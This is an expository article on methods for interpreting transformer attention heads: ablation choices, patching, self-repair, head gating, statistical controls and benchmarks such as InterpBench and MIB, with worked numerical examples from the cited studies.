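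The result means that a model's algorithm can't be inferred from one head's attention map or one weight matrix. A model may match brackets perfectly even if no head attends to the last open bracket, and a head that does attend to it may write something the rest of the model doesn't use. The result doesn't rule out explanations that combine attention, values and later layers. In the table above, multiplying each attention weight by its value is enough to show that the closed pair cancels. Judging the counting heads also required their values as well as their attention ratios.

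## What does removing or replacing a head show?

Attention patterns and weights show what a head could contribute to an answer. To find out what it does contribute, researchers change its output while the model runs and measure the effect. They can remove one head, or remove all heads but one, which is how learned accuracy is measured in the counting model. They can also run the model on a corrupted input and replace one head's output with its output on the original input.

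Removing a head tests whether it is necessary, and keeping only that head tests whether it is sufficient. Restoring the head during a run on corrupted input also tests sufficiency, but the other heads still carry information about that input, which may favour the wrong answer.

### Necessary heads and sufficient heads

Suppose two heads each add 1 to $z_4 - z_5$ on a string whose answer is "4", and 0 on a corrupted version. The table shows $z_4 - z_5$ for two values of the output bias.

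| Heads that supply their signal | Bias −1.5 (AND-like pair) | Bias −0.5 (OR-like pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.5, answer "4" | +1.5, answer "4" |
| One | −0.5, answer "5" | +0.5, answer "4" |
| Neither | −1.5, answer "5" | −0.5, answer "5" |

Removing one head moves the model from the top row to the middle row, which changes the answer only in the AND-like pair, where each head is necessary. Restoring one head in a corrupted run moves the model from the bottom row to the middle row, which changes the answer only in the OR-like pair, where each head is sufficient.

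The heads are the same in both pairs, and each always changes the difference by 1. Their logit contributions add up, and the AND or OR comes from the threshold between the two answers. In a one-layer attention-only model, the threshold is its only possible source. In deeper models, a head's effect on the logits can depend on which other heads are present. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that common tests of an explanation assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever the others do.

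*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an AND-like example. It measures how much of a model's advantage on repeated text disappears when heads are replaced with averages. Removing the five strongest induction heads in this way destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the advantage, depending on the model. In four models, the damage from removing these five and the damage from removing the rest of the larger group they belong to added up to much more than the damage from removing the whole group. We would expect this if the two parts perform different steps in the same computation, since removing either one would stop it from working.

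Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found signs of OR-like redundancy. They asked models to name the main object in a picture and blocked the image information in one head at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's logit in 80% of cases. They then blocked many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model:

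$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted logit on a scale from 0 (all heads blocked) to 1 (all intact). Like a Shapley value, $\theta_h$ reflects a head's effect across many different sets of other intact heads.

Kim and colleagues used these coefficients to count how many heads they had to keep to retain 80% of the logit, and how many they had to remove to bring it below 20%. They had to remove many more heads than they had to keep, and the gap was larger in larger models. If the heads' effects added up, the two numbers would be about the same, because removing heads worth 80% would leave 20%. The gap suggests that other heads can partly replace the most important ones.

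Removal and restoration can also point to different layers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, restoration works best in layer 6 for the head numbered 2, but removal does the most damage in layer 0. The heads numbered 0, 1 and 2 restore similar amounts at their best layers (0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations).

### What to put in the head's place

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice matters. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the head's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on a randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least damage:

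$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[L(x;\, O_h \leftarrow a)\bigr]$$

$L$ is the loss, and the arrow means that $a$ replaces the head's output on every input. No other constant gives a smaller average loss, so the remaining damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant.

These methods can give very different results, as heads A and B from the earlier example show. The heads contribute $-2 + s$ and $+2 + s$, respectively, to $z_4 - z_5$, where $s$ is +1 if the answer is "4" and −1 if it is "5". The table shows what happens when we replace head B's contribution.

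| Replacement | Value | $z_4 - z_5$ if the answer is "4" | $z_4 - z_5$ if the answer is "5" | Dose for "4" and "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | +2 | −2 | +1 and +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | −3 | −2 and +2 |
| Mean | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Resample from a "4" string | 3 | +2 | 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Resample from a "5" string | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 and +1 |

The last column uses a scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They pair each input with one that has the opposite answer. If a component has the value $a$ on the input and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

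$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes it, and −1 swaps it for the opposite signal. Setting head B's output to zero doubles the signal on "5" strings and more than reverses it on "4" strings, rather than removing it, because zero is far from anything head B normally contributes.

Mean ablation removes the signal here, and the optimal constant is also 2 if the loss treats the two answers alike. But head B never contributes 2 on a real string, and in a deeper model such an unusual value could disturb later layers. Resampling uses only values that the head produces on real strings, but its effect depends on which string they come from. Ahmad and colleagues also note that mean ablation can be neutral on average without being neutral for each pair of inputs. If $a$ and $a'$ are close together, even a small distance between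 the mean and $m$ gives a large dose.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead replaces only the attention pattern, giving every token up to the current position the same weight and leaving the values unchanged. In the counting model, this would hardly harm a successful head, which already attends about equally to 0s and 1s. It might improve a failed head, since the failed heads had usable value vectors. Equal attention therefore tests the importance of a head's particular attention pattern rather than the importance of the head as a whole.

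### Patching and direct logit attribution

Patching methods compare a clean input $x$ with a corrupted input $x'$ that has a different answer. Let $D$ be the logit of the right answer for $x$ minus the logit of the wrong answer.

Activation patching replaces a head's output on one input with its output on the other. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, describe the version that puts the corrupted output into the clean run:

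$$\Delta D = D(x;\, O_h \leftarrow O_h(x')) - D(x)$$

A large drop means that the clean run depends on the head. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, goes in the other direction and measures how much of the difference a clean value restores in the corrupted run:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{D(\text{patched}) - D(\text{corrupted})}{D(\text{clean}) - D(\text{corrupted})}$$

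Activation patching lets every later component respond to the change. Path patching changes only what one later component $g$ receives from head $h$:

$$\Delta D_{h \to g} = D(x;\, O_{h \to g} \leftarrow O_h(x')) - D(x)$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching from a gradient, so one backward pass can cover all the heads:

$$\Delta D \approx \bigl(O_h(x') - O_h(x)\bigr) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial O_h}$$

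This is the basis of the gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning, with zero in place of $O_h(x')$ and the loss in place of $D$.

Direct logit attribution doesn't change the model at all. It is another name for judging a head by its logit contribution:

$$O_h(x) \cdot (w_{h,\text{right}} - w_{h,\text{wrong}})$$

As an example, suppose an early head contributes $a$ to the difference between the logits, a later head reads this value and contributes $a^2$, and the rest of the model contributes $r$. Then $D = a + a^2 + r$. On the clean input, $a = 2$ and $r = -1$, so $D = 5$. On the corrupted input, $a = 0$ and $r = -3$, so $D = -3$. Here are the results for the early head:

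| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | $a$ | 2 |
| Activation patching, corrupted into clean | (0 + 0 − 1) − 5 | −6 |
| Activation patching, clean into corrupted | (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) | 75% restored |
| Path patching through the later head | (2 + 0 − 1) − 5 | −4 |
| Attribution patching | (0 − 2) × (1 + 2 × 2) | −10 |

Direct logit attribution misses the two thirds of the early head's effect that passes through the later head. Attribution patching exaggerates the effect because the slope at $a = 2$ is steeper than the average slope between 0 and 2. If we started from the corrupted run instead, attribution patching would estimate a gain of 2, although the true gain is 6.

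The error can be much smaller in practice. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* reports a correlation of 0.983 between attribution patching and activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads.

In the counting model, the difference between the logits, $D$, is the sum of the heads' contributions. Attribution patching is therefore exact, and activation patching changes $D$ by exactly the change in the patched head's contribution. The choice of method matters much less in this model than what replaces the head's output.

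Direct logit attribution can greatly understate how much heads matter in a two-layer model. Konda trained 50 such models to classify elliptic curves from a sequence of 128 numbers. By direct logit attribution, all the attention heads together account for less than 15% of the variance of the logits, and a feed-forward block dominates. But the model computes its answer from an extra token that starts out the same for every curve. Information about the curve can reach that token only through the heads, so without them the model could not tell one curve from another.

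Konda also patched individual positions. Patching position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034, although one head in the first layer gave that position less than 1% of its attention. The same head gave position 11 about 10%, but patching position 11 had an effect below 0.01. One head's attention pattern is therefore a poor guide to which positions matter, though attention could still be relevant because other heads may attend more to position 31.

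### Self-repair and backup heads

After a researcher removes a head, later parts of the model may change their outputs and so make up for the loss. The best-known case comes from the task in which GPT-2 small has to choose between two names. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the model makes this choice to 26 heads in seven classes, known as the indirect-object circuit. Besides the name movers, the circuit includes backup name movers, which contribute more when the name movers are missing.

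*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal. Without the three name movers, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as we would expect from an OR-like group.

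To check that the backups cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs. Freezing the backups lowered the difference by another 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had risen. Other parts of the model probably made up for some of the loss.

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore compare the effect of removing a head $u$ before and after they remove a set $S$ of primary heads:

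$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. Removing random sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, lowered the figure to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

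However, the method requires knowing the primary heads before looking for backups. It also worked less well when Gong and colleagues applied it to other mechanisms. They froze each head to measure how much repair it carried, and compared this with the head's score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied the removal of whole layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B, using factual prompts. They distinguish self-repair from erasure with a simple model in which a component outputs $x = u$ and a later component adds $f$, so the final output is $x + f$. Suppose we set $x$ to zero:

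- With erasure, $f = -x$. The output was zero before the removal and is still zero.
- With self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing. The output was $u$ before the removal and is still $u$.

The removal has no effect in either case, but only in the second did the component's signal ever reach the output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. In their main experiment, they resampled the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data. Their measure compares the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is its logit contribution to that token:

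$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit.

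Some of the repair came from a source that is easy to overlook. Before calculating the logits, most transformers divide the representation by its overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head often makes the representation smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the size before the removal and $S'$ the size after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

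Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. This is a repair of about 0.29, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation might account for about 30% of self-repair. This effect also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, ablating the head shrank the representation 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. But normalisation can't correct a wrong answer by itself, because it scales all the logits by the same factor (apart from any biases added afterwards).

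Another part of the repair came from neurons in feed-forward blocks that normally counteract a head's signal and stop when that signal disappears. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that what looks like repair is usually an opposing effect already present in the intact model. Suppose a head contributes 3, and a later component always subtracts a third of whatever the head contributes. The total is 3 − 1 = 2. Removing the head brings the total to zero, a drop of 2 rather than 3. The later component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it seems to have repaired a third of the damage.

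To test this, they changed the dose $\lambda$ in small steps in four language models that judge whether statements are true. At each step, they measured how much a later component supported the right answer. If a backup switches on only when a signal is missing, its support should stay flat at first and then rise. They found approximately straight lines instead:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

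Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, which therefore supported the right answer more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

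This explains many cases of apparent repair, but probably not all. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for raising or lowering the logits of words for truth or falsity. Three of the ten heads in the indirect-object circuit didn't follow the rule. The straight lines hold only for doses between −1 and 1, and zero ablation can fall well outside this range. In these tests, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change they examined, far less than the share Rushing and Nanda suggest for ordinary text.

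### What can happen in a one-layer model?

Heads in the same layer don't receive one another's outputs, so none of them can compensate by changing its own output when another is removed. Other kinds of compensation require fewer layers.

| What makes up for the change | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Attention moves to tokens with similar values | One head |
| Normalisation enlarges the other contributions | Normalisation after the heads |
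| A feed-forward block stops opposing the signal | A feed-forward block after the heads |
| A backup head changes its output | A later layer with attention |

Attention can shift to other tokens only if we remove a token's attention score and leave the head in place. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the example of three tokens with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. If we block the first token, softmax gives its weight to the second, and the output stays at 1. In the counting model, blocking a single 1 in a long string would have little effect, because the head also attends to many other 1s with the same value.

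The simplified counting model has no normalisation or feed-forward block, so removing an entire head can't trigger self-repair. If the model still answers correctly, the other heads were already supplying enough of the signal. The one-layer arithmetic models have a feed-forward block, which could make up for some of the loss.

### Fitting gates to all heads at once

Testing heads one at a time misses OR-like groups, but there are far too many sets of heads to test them all. *Causal Head Gating*, the method with two opposing penalties, fits a gate $G_h$ for every head at the same time and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It minimises

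$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the model's loss on the task. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with $G_h$, with limits to keep it from dominating the loss. After a first fit with $\lambda = 0$, a positive $\lambda$ favours open gates and a negative one favours closed gates. If $G_h^+$ and $G_h^-$ are a head's gates in these two fits, its scores are:

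| Role | Score |
|---|---|
| Facilitating | $G_h^-$ |
| Interfering | $1 - G_h^+$ |
| Irrelevant | $G_h^+ (1 - G_h^-)$ |

A head with gates of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, scores 0.1 for facilitating, 0.1 for interfering and 0.81 for irrelevant.

In an AND-like pair, both gates should stay open even when the penalty favours closing them. In an OR-like pair, one gate can close as long as the other stays open, and random differences between fits may determine which one closes. The same head can therefore be labelled "facilitating" in one fit and "irrelevant" in the next.

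The experiments found a lot of variation. They covered four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters and repeated each fit from ten random starting points. These are the shares of heads in Llama-3.1-8B with a facilitating score of at least 0.5:

| Task | In every fit | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

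OR-like pairs can't be the whole explanation. On the syntax task, 59.2% of the heads also counted as interfering in at least one fit. Since 68.5% and 59.2% sum to 127.7%, at least 27.7% of the heads must have had each label in at least one fit. This could happen if a head cancels an unwanted constant from another head, which would help while the other head is active but could do harm once that head's gate has closed. Some of the variation may also come from the fitting procedure. In either case, a label from a single fit is weak evidence about a head's role.

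A variant of the method is meant to find heads that matter for only one form of a task. It fits the gates so that the model can still infer a task from examples but can no longer follow written instructions, or the reverse. The gates also had this effect on tasks that weren't used to fit them. When the gates were fitted to remove instruction following, accuracy at turning singular nouns into plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. When they were fitted to remove learning from examples, accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. The two abilities therefore seem to share some heads, at least for this task.

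### Rankings that disagree

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* compares the effect of removing heads with how closely their outputs resemble human brain activity. People and 17 language models completed eight kinds of sequence, such as A A A B A A A, where the next letter is B. For each head, the researchers calculated how much its outputs differed between each pair of kinds, and compared these differences with those in people's electrical brain activity (EEG).

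The heads most similar to the brain were hardly more likely to affect the model's answer. The rank correlation between brain similarity and the effect of patching averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077. Eight kinds of sequence form only 28 pairs, so the similarity scores may be noisy, which would weaken any correlation. But removing heads in order of brain similarity also produced very different results from removing them in order of patching effect.

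| Heads removed in order of | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The patching score has an advantage in this comparison because it already measures a head's effect on the right answer. Removing the brain-like heads still did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. But removing one group of them, the heads that attend to the letter that occurs only once, did less damage on average than removing random heads.

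Removing a head can also hurt performance without destroying the information we might expect that head to supply. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated letters lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. These heads tend to represent the abstract pattern and are in similar layers to the heads that represent it best. But after they were removed, a classifier could still identify the pattern with 100% accuracy from the outputs of later heads.

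Scores based on logit contributions can disagree with ablation too. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a model that detects prompt injections, which are inputs designed to manipulate a language model. They score head $h$ in layer $k$ by

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\, C_{k,h}\, \alpha_k$$

$\Delta$ is the head's logit contribution in favour of "injection" over "benign", $C$ is its share of the layer's attention output, and $\alpha$ is the layer's share of the total contribution from attention. The experiment removed the six heads that dominated on correctly detected attacks and, separately, the six that dominated on correctly accepted benign prompts. Each set was chosen by the full score, by $\Delta$ alone or by $C$ alone.

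| Heads dominant on | Chosen by | Fewer attacks detected | Fewer benign prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Full score | 257 | −50 |
| Attacks | $\Delta$ alone | 161 | −32 |
| Attacks | $C$ alone | 117 | −8 |
| Benign prompts | Full score | 138 | 9 |
| Benign prompts | $\Delta$ alone | 273 | −47 |
| Benign prompts | $C$ alone | 130 | 8 |

Selecting heads by the full score identified the most important ones for attacks, but selecting by $\Delta$ alone identified a more damaging set among the heads dominant on benign prompts. All the effects were small relative to the dataset's roughly 10,000 attacks, and the comparison did not include random sets of heads.

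Every removal mainly made the model worse at detecting attacks, even when the removed heads had been chosen because they dominated on benign prompts. In four of the six cases, the model also accepted more benign prompts, as it would if the removal had only shifted the threshold towards "benign". The removed heads may have supplied a constant push towards "injection". If so, part of the measured damage comes from losing that constant, not information about the prompt.

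## How can a verdict on a head be checked?

Researchers can't safely name a head after a task just because it attends to the right tokens and the model does worse without it. The head may behave differently on other inputs, other heads might have passed the same tests, or the tests might be unable to pick out the right heads. To check, researchers try a wider range of inputs, compare the head with controls, and apply their methods to models in which somebody decided in advance what each head does.

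### Other inputs

The counting task tests its heads on strings longer than any in training, but ordinary text varies in many more ways than length. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text, and applies it to Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

Earlier work had found an early-layer head that helps this model keep track of line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one, and so helps to compute how long the line is. On the broader sample, the same head did two other things:

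- The model splits years such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- The model splits long words such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head often attends from the later part to the earlier one.

Luger and colleagues also checked whether the three behaviours differ inside the head. They took the token pairs with the largest outputs and looked for the few directions in which the head's queries, keys and outputs vary most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. They treat this as a hint, because the directions with the most variation needn't be the ones that determine attention. A more direct test, which they propose but haven't run, would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and see whether together they reproduce the original.

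Even the description of the years was too broad. From the examples, the head seemed to handle every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A wider sample can also lead to one broader label instead of several. Another head in the same model selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it is most active contains such a question. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, it copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, such as the right option or the next speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that the head does a single job, but they don't have a description of it precise enough to test on every example.

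Clear results on purpose-built sentences can also mislead. A third head seems to attend to things that don't belong. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, the country's name attended most to the one foreign city 98% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear, and some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places.

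Luger and colleagues could explain one example only after looking at an earlier head. In a text about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", because the earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries probably explains only part of the original 0.87.

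### Why one head can have several jobs

Because the attention score is a dot product, a head can use some entries of its queries and keys to match the two parts of a year and others to match line breaks. The two jobs don't interfere much if they rarely come up at the same position. The head's output also has many entries, so it can write the results in different directions for later parts of the model to read separately. A neuron in a feed-forward block has only one direction to write in. If it responds to both years and line breaks, the rest of the model needs other neurons to distinguish the two cases.

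This makes a single quality score depend on the mixture of inputs. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by the following invented amounts:

| Job | Share of tokens | Increase in loss on those tokens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 1% | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| Long words | 10% | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Years | 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.002 |

The average increase is 0.032, and most of it comes from long words, although each use of the head matters least there. On a collection of dates, the same head would score up to 2.0. The average can be close to zero if the head helps with one job and harms another. For a head with several jobs, it is better to report a separate score for each job, along with how often that job comes up.

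### Heads for word meanings

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested whether heads that seem to work out a word's meaning really serve that general function. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured each head's attention from the ambiguous noun to the word before it, which settles the meaning. They compared two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

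In the small model, head 2 of layer 3 stood out, with an average weight of 0.76 on the deciding word. But a previous-token head would also score well on these sentences, because the deciding word always comes directly before the noun. Rivière and Trott therefore ran three more tests:

1. They subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token.
2. They separated the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb".
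3. They used sentences in which a verb or a noun settles the meaning, as in "He swung the bat".

No head in the small model passed all three tests. Head 2 attended more to the deciding words than to previous tokens in general, but when the words were separated, it attended mostly to "of". Head 1 of the same layer still attended to the deciding word at a distance, but it no longer passed the first test at the end of training. The heads that attended to deciding verbs were almost entirely different from those that attended to deciding nouns. In the larger model, several heads attended to the deciding word regardless of its position or part of speech.

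However, these more general heads mattered much less to the model. Rivière and Trott disabled the heads' query and key matrices and measured how well distances between the model's representations of a word still predicted people's judgments of how related two uses of it are. The effect on performance was about 30 times larger in the small model. The larger model has 384 heads instead of 24, so other heads may do the same work. The heads that attend most reliably to the right word are therefore not necessarily essential to the model's performance.

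### Comparing with chance

A high score means little if a head with no special job could get it too. Which control is useful depends on what might have produced the score:

| Control | What it suggests if it does equally well |
|---|---|
| Random heads from the same layer | Changing any head there has a similar effect |
| Shuffled labels | The classifier can memorise the answers |
| An untrained model | The architecture is enough to produce the score |

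Hewitt and Liang's random parts of speech are a control of the second kind. The random heads of Zsámboki and colleagues are a control of the third kind, and 1.3% of them separated the two answers perfectly. If the heads of an untrained 16-head counting model were like these random heads, the model would contain at least one perfect head about 19% of the time ($1 - 0.987^{16}$). Finding one perfect head in a trained model would therefore be weak evidence that training produced it.

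With several random heads as controls, one can calculate how surprising a result is. If $b$ of $m$ controls score at least as high as the head in question, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

is the probability of ranking at least this high by chance. At least 19 controls are needed for $p$ to reach 0.05. With a single control, it can't fall below 0.5, though one can combine the results for several heads.

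Rivière and Trott's study of the larger model shows how a control can change the conclusion. They chose the six heads that attended most consistently to the deciding words, and matched each with a head from the same layer that attended to them less consistently. Averaged over all layers, disabling the chosen heads did slightly more damage than disabling the controls. But in the last layer, where the model's representations predict human judgments best, the damage did not differ. Without the controls, a researcher could have taken any damage there as evidence that the chosen heads had a special role. But if the six heads duplicate one another, disabling them one at a time would also have little effect.

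In the small model, ablating the chosen heads did clearly more damage than ablating the controls. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the layer has only four heads, with two chosen and two used as controls. Even if attention had nothing to do with importance, the chosen two would be the two most important heads one time in six by chance. The statistical tests use many checkpoints, but these aren't independent because they come from a single training run.

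Another control is to repeat the measurements on other training runs, which shows whether a finding holds for more than one trained model. Rivière and Trott repeated the attention measurements, but not the ablations, on nine versions of the small model with different random starting weights. In every run, attention to the deciding word rose between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Training therefore seems to produce such a head reliably, though not always in the same layer.

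### Writing the heads as a program

None of these controls can confirm that a method finds the right heads, because nobody knows for certain which heads are the right ones in an ordinary trained model. One way around this is to write a program and convert it into a transformer. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, does this for programs in a small language called RASP. The language has only operations that a transformer can carry out. As an example, here is a program in plain words that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

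```
is_x     = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
earlier  = all positions up to the current one
fraction = average of is_x over earlier
```

For the input x a x b, the fractions are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Tracr gives each variable its own entries in the model's running representation so that the variables can't interfere. It turns the first line, which processes each token separately, into a feed-forward block, and the other two lines into an attention head. The head's QK weights give equal attention to all the selected positions and almost none to the others, and its OV weights copy the average of `is_x` into the entries for `fraction`. Tracr then assigns the steps to layers so that each step comes after the ones it depends on.

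When a model's weights are constructed rather than trained, as in Fraknói's hand-built counting head, we know exactly what each component does. But such models look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of these models' weights and activations are zero, and that no two variables share a direction. A method could do well on them by exploiting these peculiarities.

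### Training a model to follow a program

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that learned by gradient descent to follow a known program. For 85 of them, the program comes from Tracr. The remaining one follows a simplified version of the circuit that chooses between two names. Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a component of the new model, usually a randomly chosen head or the feed-forward block in the corresponding layer. They then train the model to satisfy three conditions:

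$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + L_{\text{swap}} + L_{\text{strict}}$$

(This is the later version. The original updates the weights for each term separately.)

Consider a program that subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening brackets, with one head assigned to each share. At the end of `( ) ( (`, the answer is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The first term penalises any other answer. For the second term, we replace the output of the opening-bracket head with its output on `) ) ( )`, where the share is 1/4. The answer should be 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, as it would be if we had changed that variable in the program. For the third term, we replace the output of a component that has no assigned step, and the answer should remain 1/2.

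Only the third condition is new. Without it, the assigned heads can pass every swap while other components do part of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues found this in models trained with only the first two terms.

### Do ablation and patching find the right components?

The result depends on what replaces a component's output. The table shows the median share of answers that change in two InterpBench models when a single component's output is replaced.

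| Component | Resampled output | Mean output | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, in the circuit | 86% | 67% | 93% |
| Bracket model, outside the circuit | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Spam detector, in the circuit | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Spam detector, outside the circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Resampling and mean ablation separate the two groups, but zero ablation doesn't. In the spam detector, zero ablation misses the circuit completely, while ablating one component outside the circuit changes 10% of the answers. The training explains at least part of this, because the third condition prevents outside components from carrying information but still lets them supply a constant, which zero ablation removes. Heads A and B in the counting example have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues also allow that the models may not follow their programs completely.

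The right circuit can also fail a test of sufficiency. In a model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages at once. None of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, and about 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Replacing many components at once can put a model in a state that never occurred in training.

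They also compared automatic methods for finding circuits, which score the connections between components. They measured each method by its ROC AUC, the probability that a random connection in the circuit scores higher than a random one outside it. On 16 models, a method called ACDC did best or about as well as the best. ACDC works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and drops those with little effect. Attribution patching did much worse. A random AUC from ACDC was higher than a random AUC from attribution patching 91% of the time.

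A refined version of attribution patching uses integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points between the two inputs. This version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. In the earlier example with an early head that contributes $a + a^2$, ordinary attribution patching estimated −10 instead of −6. The slope falls steadily from 5 at $a = 2$ to 1 at $a = 0$, so the average is 3, and 3 × (−2) gives the correct −6.

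### A benchmark for trained models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested such methods on one model with a known circuit and on four ordinary language models. Nobody knows the right circuit in the ordinary models, so the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

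$m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, with everything outside the circuit patched from another input. $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything patched. A circuit with $f = 1$ prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes and computes their average distance from 1:

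$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. Lower is better. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to half of the connections, and then improve steadily to 1, scores 0.75, which is about what random circuits get.

| Method | Known circuit: ROC AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
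| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
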